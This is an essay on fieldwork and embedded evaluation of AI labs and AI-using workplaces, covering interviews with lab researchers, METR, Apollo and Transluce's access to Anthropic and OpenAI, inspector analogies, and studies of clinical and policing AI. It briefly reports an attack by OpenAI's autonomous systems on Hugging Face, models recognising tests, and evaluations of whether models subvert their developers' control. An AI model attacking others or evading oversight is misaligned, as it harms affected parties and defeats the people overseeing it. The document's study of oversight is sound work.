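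Journalists and other writers provide a different kind of access. Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, calls her work an "anthropology of disruption". She told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that she had spoken off the record with researchers at frontier labs, for an hour each, about AI and its effects on the world. Some were friends or acquaintances, and others were strangers.

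Sun asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who got Bs at school. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Most of the people Sun knows in the industry expect mass job losses within a few years, and she says it isn't unusual for lab researchers to think there is about a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone.

She asked them why they were building it anyway. Many expected a far better world if AI went well, with an end to disease and much cheaper goods. Many also believed that somebody would build it whatever they did, so they might as well try to make it safer and earn a share of the money. A smaller group, including some influential people, didn't much care whether humans stayed in control. One man at a conference told her he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things.

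Sun's project relies on hour-long conversations, so it has the weaknesses of interviews. It doesn't count how many people hold each view, and readers can't check what anyone said. She has an advantage over a stranger with a questionnaire, since she lives among these people and goes to their parties. Her conversations could also suggest questions for an anonymous survey to answer, such as how many lab researchers are indifferent to human control.

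Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, wondered whether these people meant what they said or were posturing. Sun accepted that some of it was exaggerated. Talk of a "permanent underclass", for instance, is partly an edgy joke about people who own no share in AI when it replaces their labour. But she said young workers had told her they took jobs at AI labs because they feared ending up in that underclass. A friend studying for a doctorate in AI at Berkeley told her that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early and join the labs. That is hearsay, but it's a claim about behaviour that the university's records could confirm or refute. If many safety researchers are leaving independent institutions for the same reason, it would matter to anyone who relies on outside criticism of the labs.

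Sun argues that the beliefs of people in AI matter because so few of them shape the technology. Her example is Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies, which she attributes to principle because the company could have made money from the sales. If she is right, the most important people to study are the handful who make such decisions, who are also the best able to turn fieldworkers away. Her conversations with ordinary researchers are much weaker evidence of how a lab will behave.

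The belief that someone else will build dangerous AI anyway could still affect a safeguard. A researcher who finds a fault in a new model might keep quiet because a rival is about to release something worse. Or the same researcher might insist on a delay, despite having told Sun that delays are pointless. LaPiere's study of hotels shows that what people say can be a poor guide to what they do, so a fieldworker would need to be at the lab when someone discovered such a fault.

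## Are the evaluators now embedded in AI companies doing fieldwork?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work in their offices, use company equipment and question some of their staff. These embedded evaluators do some of what a fieldworker does, but they come to answer predetermined questions about risk and spend much of their time on data. At OpenAI, they also work under rules about conversation that would make an ethnography almost impossible to write.

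### Who got in, and on what terms

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release, after most decisions about it had been made. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since a model may do damage inside the company long before the public can use it. The paper adds that a model may recognise that it is being tested, and that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, controls and norms, which a test of the model can't examine. This last point is close to the usual argument for ethnography. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trouble arose long before the development of the version that outside testers would normally have seen.

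After the details of that attack became public, both companies promised to let outsiders in. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials with programmers, had begun to receive this access. It compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and a workspace.

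OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI arrangements whose terms are clearest, those with Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out most of the conditions.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
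|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI approves in advance |
| Duration | Announced October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Scope | Risk assessments | Whether models subvert their developers' control in training, evaluations or internal use | How well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Contact with employees | About 15 interviews in METR's first long assessment | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must join the loop before substantive talks with others | On site, but without "employee-like" access |
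| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
| Right to disclose limits | METR can say that Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on it | Apollo can explain how redactions and refusals affected its conclusions | Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined and whether this mattered |

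METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, analyses what happens inside a model as it works, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than outside assessment, although he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help.

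Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its own part of the programme doesn't meet it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal staff messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

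The lack of Slack access would bother an ethnographer more than almost anything else in these agreements. Employees in an interview know who is asking and answer the questions an assessor has thought of, whereas their old messages show them arguing with each other about whatever worried them that week. Whyte would have learned very little about the Nortons if Doc had had to approve which men he could speak to.

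### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to completed fieldwork. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up AI development.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so most of it came before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Over 11 weeks, that is roughly half a year of one person's work, which would be respectable for an ethnographer. But the team held only about 15 interviews, and most of its evidence was numerical, including benchmark scores, the computing power Anthropic used for training, headcounts and records of how much staff used AI.

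METR saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try them itself. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received permission to do so. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected.

The main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff didn't all agree, and they said a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

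Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a stretch before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it was.

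METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. By that estimate, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old rate, it would be moving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It was much less sure about the 80%, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on a figure.

The interviews helped explain the numbers. One researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. These useful leads would be hard to get from a benchmark. METR also learned when models became available to most employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

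Anthropic's staff had also answered informal emoji polls on Slack, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which was sensible after its trials with programmers. A person can set up ten experiments in an afternoon and still wait a week for the computers to run them. Colleagues can also normally see who chose which emoji on Slack, so the polls may partly have measured what staff thought was normal to say in front of one another. An ethnographer would have wanted to know how the first few votes affected the later ones.

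METR's most ethnographic finding came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

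The public sentence was arguably true, but it would have given readers a different impression from the one Anthropic's staff had. This gap between what an organisation tells the public and what it tells itself resembles the say-do gap, and it also matters for safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

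### What Anthropic took out

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions relied on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but wrote that readers still had to depend on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

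Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. Someone who learns exactly how one company doubled its research speed may be able to copy it, and the people most worried about rapid AI progress should want that least. An assessment of research speed is probably the hardest kind to publish, because evidence of a speedup often shows how to get one. But Anthropic made the redactions and would also gain commercially from them, and an outsider can't tell how many served each purpose.

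On 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

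Ethnographers also hide things from readers, but usually different things. Alice Goffman disguised the neighbourhood and its residents but described what they did in detail, whereas METR named the company and left out much of what it had found there. METR is in a better position than Goffman in one respect, because the evidence still exists. Anthropic could show it to another evaluator, or to a parliamentary committee in private. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI similarly provides for the unredacted findings to go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

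Readers of METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack had to take less on trust. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that anyone who read the report carefully could interpret the events about as well as she could. She argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only its conclusion, outsiders can't easily tell whether the investigation was thorough or friendly to the company.

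### How close is this to participant observation?

An ethnographer usually goes to a site to understand how its members live or work, and often doesn't know at first what the study is about. It took Whyte 18 months to discover his subject. Evaluators go in to estimate a risk. Apollo will examine four claims about OpenAI's models. The first is that training didn't give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. With four months and four claims to test, Apollo's staff couldn't justify spending a week finding out why two teams avoid each other at lunch, even if the answer turned out to matter.

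Cotra's view of the job leaves more room for surprises. She thinks it is too early for evaluators to "verify" safety claims, because companies make few claims precise enough to check. She would rather evaluators investigate by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding many ways to gather evidence. That sounds much like how Burawoy worked in the Zambian mines, with a theory he was willing to revise. METR kept sole control of its methods at Anthropic, so it could presumably have worked this way, within the limits of what the company agreed to show it.

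Evaluators also take less part in the daily work around them. Donald Roy operated a machine and Melville Dalton calculated the steelworkers' pay, so they learned what people in those jobs learn. METR's staff at Anthropic have desks and laptops, but everyone knows that they are there to assess the company. This is more honest than Dalton's story about studying psychology, but people will probably be more careful around them as a result. Goodfire's researchers may come closer to a member's role because OpenAI will use their findings to improve its models. They will have more reason to join ordinary working conversations, though they will also be less detached from the people they are helping.

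Six weeks can be long enough to learn something useful. It is about 30 working days, which gives an observer a 79% chance of being present at least once for something that happens independently on 5% of days, and the College of Policing's researchers learned useful things in less time. But Transluce will spend its time examining evaluations and transcripts, so it will see a practice of this sort only if it leaves traces there. It will also arrive just before Christmas, when a company may not be working as it usually does.

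In some ways evaluators see far more than an ethnographer could. Apollo can examine checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of its training, and Transluce can read raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Evaluators can also run the same test a thousand times. An ethnographer who sat in on a meeting where Anthropic's staff discussed their estimate of the speedup could have described who looked worried, but she couldn't have judged whether they had calculated it correctly. Staff who believed in a worthless evaluation might also persuade her that it was a good one.

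An ethnographer would be better placed than an evaluator to explain how an estimate of just below two became "not yet by a factor of 2" in public. Several people presumably read that wording before it was released, and she might learn whether anyone objected and whether they saw it as caution, good public relations or nothing worth discussing. She could also follow a safety objection from the day someone raised it. Evaluators could do this too, but they would need to stay through the dull months when no report is due, and employees would need to confide in them.

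### What talking to an outsider can cost

Apollo may publish something it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

The rule is reasonable in some ways, since employees repeat rumours and misremember things, and a company has a fair interest in keeping gossip out of a published safety report. An honest evaluator would want to check such claims anyway. But a large part of any ethnography consists of things people said that no document confirms, and the rule would exclude that material. It also makes confidentiality difficult. Apollo has to take a statement to OpenAI to get it confirmed, and if only three people knew the fact, the company may be able to guess who mentioned it. This process also conflicts with Whyte's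 advice never to tell one person what another had said.

Employees at OpenAI had a recent reason to take this seriously. On 9 October, five weeks before the pilots began, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

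The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Nobody outside the company can tell from this which account is right. An employee can share too much with an evaluator, a company can use a confidentiality rule to punish someone for telling an awkward truth, and both can happen in the same case. Whoever was right, the remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving an outside evaluator, and any of them might decide it is safest to tell the next evaluator very little.

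The list of approved employees could help with this, because someone on the list at least knows that the conversation is allowed, which may not have been clear before. The list would do little for an employee who wants to report something the company would rather keep quiet. Mowshowitz reports that former safety researchers at OpenAI found the conditions of the pilots unacceptable.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

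Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank examiners is a good one, though it may not be entirely in Anthropic's favor. Regulators have stationed staff inside large American banks for decades, and their main worry is capture, in which an inspector comes to see things as the bank does.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had failed to act. Beim interviewed staff, and his 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, feared contradicting their superiors, and diluted their findings until everyone could agree. Examiners relied on a bank's goodwill for information, so they avoided quarrels with it. One manager described seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

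Beim's evidence has limits. He studied one regulator and relied on interviews with people who had just lived through a disaster that made their earlier caution look foolish. But three weeks is shorter than any of the stays at OpenAI, so a short assignment may not be much protection.

Better evidence about the New York Fed came from one of its examiners. It hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in 2011 and placed her at the bank Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in 2014. On the recordings, a senior colleague presses her to soften her finding that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. It denied that her finding was the reason, and a judge threw out her lawsuit. The recordings don't establish why she lost her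 job, but they captured the kind of pressure that Beim's informants could only describe. Such evidence is awkward to obtain, because few institutions would agree in advance to be recorded.

Nuclear inspection is a closer match on access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and federal rules entitle them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The rules also forbid plant staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming, which limits the observer effect. A plant can't lawfully fire someone for reporting a safety problem to the commission. The commission moves its inspectors to another site after some years so they don't get too attached to one.

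These terms are excellent by the standards of AI, but they didn't stop inspectors from missing a very serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining still held back the pressure. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the commission's inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but, like the people who saw NASA's damaged seals, hadn't recognised how important they were. The inspectors also hadn't fully passed the information on.

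For AI, this favours technical evaluators, who are more likely than an ethnographer to realise that an odd result matters. Access alone isn't enough to recognise such a result. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, makes a similar point in EconoTimes, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Inspectors also have legal powers that evaluators lack. The nuclear commission can shut down a reactor, and bank regulators can order a bank to change its practices. METR can publish a report but can't require anyone to act on it. But the law keeps secret most of what bank examiners find, and evaluators at AI companies have so far told the public more than those examiners do.

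### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, and OpenAI's protocols for its pilots cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It took no payment for the assessment at Anthropic, but it did use free tokens (the units in which companies measure and sell model use).

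Some critics have pointed to personal and financial ties instead. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, for which the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. This connection is worth disclosing, but it is rather distant and is weak evidence of what METR's staff would do if they found something bad.

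METR's dependence on access seems more important. A company lets evaluators in voluntarily and can decide not to invite them back, which would leave METR with much less to assess. Beim described examiners at the New York Fed in a similar position, except that they could rely on the law. METR's staff also work in the same small field as the people they assess, and many of them care about the same dangers. An evaluator may therefore identify with the people being assessed before arriving, while an ethnographer might come to do so gradually.

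So far METR hasn't behaved much like a captured inspector. It told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, that the company's public wording was less informative than it could have been, and that the models might have crossed a warning threshold. It had also criticised Anthropic's earlier survey of 16 employees. But METR has agreed with the company's central claim of low risk each time, and the public can't see the evidence needed to judge whether it was right to agree.

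The evaluators' right to disclose limits helps here because readers can learn when a company refused a request, but it doesn't cover requests the evaluators never made. METR didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, and it may have had a good reason, such as a shortage of time. But an evaluator who was becoming too comfortable would probably start by asking for less, and there would be no refusal to report.

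## What has fieldwork found in workplaces that use AI?

Most of the long field studies of AI at work concern systems older than today's language models. These systems classified medical images, predicted crime or gave patients a risk score, and they usually couldn't explain their answers. A newer model might explain its answers better, but it won't fix a slow internet connection or make doctors more receptive to calls from nurses. Since fieldwork is slow, it is worth asking whether a better evaluation could have produced each finding before anyone relied on the system.

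### Eye tests in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the process could take up to ten weeks. Google built an AI system that could read a picture with more than 90% accuracy and give a result in under ten minutes.

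*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared a deep-learning system with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's screening programme. All the images were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge, so the comparison couldn't show how often a nurse in an ordinary clinic would take a picture that the system rejected. Liu and colleagues had left a similar gap by excluding the pictures that people were most likely to disagree about.

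Google then put its system into 11 clinics, and its researchers visited regularly over eight months to observe and interview the nurses. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that the nurses varied in how well they could read the pictures themselves. One nurse said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

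The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans, but nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. If a system rejects a fifth of images and is correct on 90% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for 72% of all images (0.8 × 0.9). A rejection is safer than a wrong answer, but at first the clinics had to send every patient with a rejected image to a specialist on another day, even if the patient's eyes looked healthy to the nurse. Some of these patients would lose a day's work, and each needless appointment took up the time of one of the country's few specialists.

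The nurses tried to get around the problem by retaking or editing the pictures, which wasted time. The system also had to upload each image to Google's servers, and several clinics had poor connections. At one of them, patients had been waiting since six in the morning, and the nurse could screen only ten in the first two hours.

Beede (2020) reports in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the fieldwork led the team to change the research protocol so that eye specialists looked at a rejected image and the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral. She says the change reduced unnecessary travel but doesn't say by how much. Beede had a much more direct effect on a safeguard than Gusterson had at Livermore or Vaughan had at NASA before the second accident. It probably helped that she worked for the company that made the system.

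*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported the results of the trial that ran alongside the fieldwork. The analysis covered 7,651 patients at nine clinics. Of every 100 patients with sight-threatening disease, the system identified about 91, and the regional specialists who checked the same images identified about 85. The two were almost equally good at recognising patients without such disease. At least on this measure, the system was as accurate in the clinics as Google had hoped.

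The clinics referred 2,412 of these patients, or 31.5%, because of eye disease, a rejected image or poor eyesight. But the accuracy figures don't measure how many reached a specialist, how long they waited, or whether fewer people went blind. Specialists also checked every image as a precaution, so the trial can't show how well a nurse and the AI would have managed alone.

Google could have found the high rejection rate in advance by running the system on every picture from a few ordinary clinics, without letting the results affect anyone's care. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial like this at 12 breast-screening sites in London, where researchers checked whether the AI worked with the clinics' systems and whether the images differed from those it had processed before. Another option is to test on consecutive patients, so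 that testers can't leave out awkward cases. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* mentions such a test of a different system on 30,000 people at three British centres.

A silent trial wouldn't have shown how nurses and patients would respond to a rejected image, because nobody would have acted on the rejection. It would also have missed that nurses liked the prospect of using the AI's results as proof of their assessments, which several said doctors dismissed ("They don't believe us").

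*Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment on the trial in The Lancet Digital Health, pointed out that nobody had yet validated solutions to the slow connections or the problems with cameras and their operators.

### What radiologists do with a second opinion

Hospitals often present a doctor's review as the safeguard against AI errors. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied how this review worked at a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They spent more than 500 hours there over ten months, starting in January 2019. They followed 40 radiologists in three departments, documented over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews.

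The radiology departments used AI to look for lung cancer and breast cancer, and to judge the maturity of children's bones. In each department, the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. The two disagreed in most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, and the AI never gave a reason for its answer. All the radiologists looked at the AI's answer, but only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly let it influence theirs.

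When the lung tool marked an unexpected spot, these radiologists zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through the neighbouring images and compared earlier scans. One examined three spots he hadn't noticed himself, accepting two and rejecting the other. Another put a case aside when the AI stopped working, and finished it reluctantly after learning that the results weren't coming.

The breast radiologists each saw over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes per patient. Their tool marked many areas that they had already judged harmless, so they glanced at its marks and moved on. "I blow so many things off," one said. The hospital's computers presumably recorded that a radiologist opened the AI's results for every patient.

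The results for children's bones show that a test can be accurate without measuring what matters to the user. In published tests, the tool matched radiologists' judgments of whether a child's development was normal more than 95% of the time. At Urbanside, its estimate of the bone's age was close to the radiologists' in only a third of cases. Both figures can be right. A radiologist put one boy's bone age at eight or nine, while the tool put it closer to ten, and either age might count as normal for him. The radiologists also worked in whole years, so they didn't know how to interpret an answer like "11 years 8 months". The tool's makers could have tested for this beforehand by comparing the ages as well as the judgments about normal development.

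Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when people review AI without engaging with it, the apparent teamwork is close to automation. That is true of someone who accepts every answer without thinking, but not of the breast radiologists, who mostly ignored the AI and did the diagnosis themselves. Accepting every answer lets the AI's mistakes reach the patient, while ignoring them all leaves the hospital no safer than it was before it bought the tool.

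It isn't clear that the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore the AI, because Lebovitz and colleagues couldn't follow patients long enough to learn who had cancer. In one case, a radiologist had called a woman back because of a spot the AI hadn't marked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged the spot harmless. The AI may have been right about her and still have missed cancers in other women.

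The study also can't fully explain why the lung department was different. Its radiologists were often very unsure whether they had found every nodule, so they had more use for another opinion, and they had detailed three-dimensional scans to check it against. The breast radiologists had less time and thought their tool was worse. Three departments are too few to separate these explanations. The radiologists were also often teaching students as they worked, which may have made some of them more careful than they would have been alone.

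Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI. Wrong suggestions influenced their decisions, whereas the breast radiologists at Urbanside took little notice of any suggestions. But these physicians were using the AI for the first time, and the breast radiologists had years of experience with a tool they considered nearly useless. How well people check AI may depend a lot on what they have come to expect from it, so a test before launch may not predict how they will behave a year later.

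A hospital could measure how often review fails by occasionally slipping a case with a known AI error into the queue and counting how often the radiologist catches it. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff check. This would give a much better estimate than 500 hours of watching. Observation is more useful for learning why review fails. If radiologists dismiss the AI because of its false alarms, telling them to pay more attention probably won't help for long.

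Radiology tools have improved since 2019. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* describes AI that matches or exceeds physicians' performance, and reports that the number of radiologists is still growing. If some radiologists ignore these better tools, their patients lose more than the patients at Urbanside did.

### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can shut down a patient's organs. Doctors can treat it if they notice it early, but its symptoms resemble those of many other illnesses. In November 2018 the emergency department at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, an AI system that scored each patient's risk every hour. Nurses on a rapid response team watched the scores on an iPad and phoned the doctor in charge when a patient's risk was high.

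The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied Sepsis Watch, a hospital system, from its development onwards, and described that stage in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018). She continued the research with Elizabeth Anne Watkins, and they followed the system for two years in all. They argue in their report, *Repairing Innovation*, that introducing the system broke some of the hospital's routines and relationships, and that nurses did most of the work of mending them. They call this "repair work", and say that organisations often overlook and undervalue it.

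Nurses don't normally tell senior doctors which patients to worry about. Hao (2023), in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, reports one nurse's reaction to a plan to have them do this: "Are you kidding me?" The nurses worked in a different part of the hospital, often didn't know the doctors they were calling, and hadn't seen the patients. The system estimated a patient's risk without giving a reason. When doctors asked for one, the nurse Dina Sarro had no good answer, "because it's based on an algorithm", as she explains in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

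Many of the doctors also didn't think the hospital had much of a problem with sepsis. They spent their days on broken bones and other emergencies, while the managers saw the statistics on deaths. Some doctors considered the calls a nuisance.

The head nurses held pizza parties to win over their colleagues. The nurses learned when doctors were least busy and, according to Hao, decided to make only one call a day, in which they discussed several high-risk patients together. This made the calls more welcome, but it may have delayed some alerts. If alerts came in evenly around the clock and nurses saved them all for one daily call, the average alert would wait 12 hours. They presumably phoned sooner about the sickest patients. Even so, an estimate of the benefit of hourly scores would have been too high if it assumed that doctors heard about them at once.

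Hospital managers and staff said that Sepsis Watch had greatly reduced deaths, though Hao describes their evidence as anecdotal. According to Royer's (2020) summary of their report, *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins wondered whether the improvement came from the nurses' calls, which kept sepsis on the doctors' minds, rather than from the alerts themselves. If most of the improvement came from the calls, another hospital that installed Sepsis Watch without a team of nurses to make them might gain very little.

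Fieldwork could raise this question but not answer it. A trial could answer it if the nurses made the same number of calls every week but chose patients with the AI in some weeks and with the hospital's older rules in others.

Testing the model on old patient records wouldn't have revealed the nurses' work, because those records didn't contain any of these calls. But the hospital didn't need an ethnographer to find out that nurses would feel awkward about the calls. The project team noticed this early in the design, while talking to staff. Having nurses and doctors act out a few alerts for an afternoon would have revealed much of the rest.

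Repair work is harder to notice once it succeeds. Suppose a manager sees the alerts running smoothly a few years later and cuts the nurses' team. The AI would score exactly as well as before on any test of its predictions, but fewer doctors would act on them. A fieldworker's description of who makes the alerts work could prevent that mistake, if somebody keeps it and reads it.

Elish thought that Sepsis Watch succeeded partly because Duke's own clinicians led the project and designed it for one department, and she doubted that other hospitals could simply copy it. *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025), a report by the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), lists the later expansion of a second version to Duke Regional Hospital. This is a fairly easy test of whether the project can be copied, because the two hospitals belong to the same health system.

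### People who reinterpret the output

The nurses at Duke passed on the AI's warnings even when they couldn't explain them. Intelligence officers in the Dutch police went further with a system that predicted where crimes would happen. Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva did 31 months of fieldwork on this system and published the results in 2022 as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*. Two of them also worked on the study of hiring at MultiCo.

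The intelligence officers' job was to pass the predictions to police managers, and at first they did only that. Later they began to interpret the predictions for managers, who wanted to know why a place was at risk. The officers couldn't tell how the algorithm had reached its answers, so they supplied their own explanations. Eventually they chose which predictions to pass on and replaced some of them with their own judgement.

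The officers may have improved the advice, since they knew things about local crime that weren't in the data. But managers who thought they were following an algorithm were partly following a colleague, and an audit of the algorithm for accuracy or bias would not have examined the advice they received. No test of the model could have predicted the officers' influence. An auditor could have detected it later by comparing the algorithm's output with that advice, but only if the police had kept both and someone had thought to compare them. The researchers knew to look for it because they had spent 31 months with the officers.

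The sociologist Sarah Brayne found a different problem when she interviewed Los Angeles police officers and joined them on patrol for *Predict and Surveil* (2020). Under one programme, the police decided whom to watch by giving people points, such as five for being on parole or probation and one for each contact with the police. Officers then looked out for people with high scores, and each time they stopped someone, that person's score could rise again.

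The score therefore measured police attention as well as risk. A standard accuracy test might have missed this, because the data used to check the predictions would have included the same stops and arrests. But anyone who read the scoring rules carefully could have seen the danger without doing fieldwork. In 2019 the department's inspector general reviewed the programme and criticised how the police had run it, and the police ended it that year. Brayne mostly saw the programme from the police side, so finding out how it affected the people they stopped would require fieldwork in those people's neighbourhoods.

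People in social welfare also reinterpret AI output. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) reports on an English organisation that was introducing a predictive tool (not a language model) into a programme to prevent falls among older people. Reinmund spent more than 100 hours there as a participant observer between December 2022 and May 2023, and the team conducted 53 interviews.

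The tool showed how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction. People at the organisation tried to use this to work out which services somebody needed, but it didn't show that. For example, the tool might rely heavily on a woman's age, which may be a good guide to whether she will fall, but no service can change her age. The designers could probably have discovered this confusion in a week by giving a few staff some sample results and asking what they would do next.

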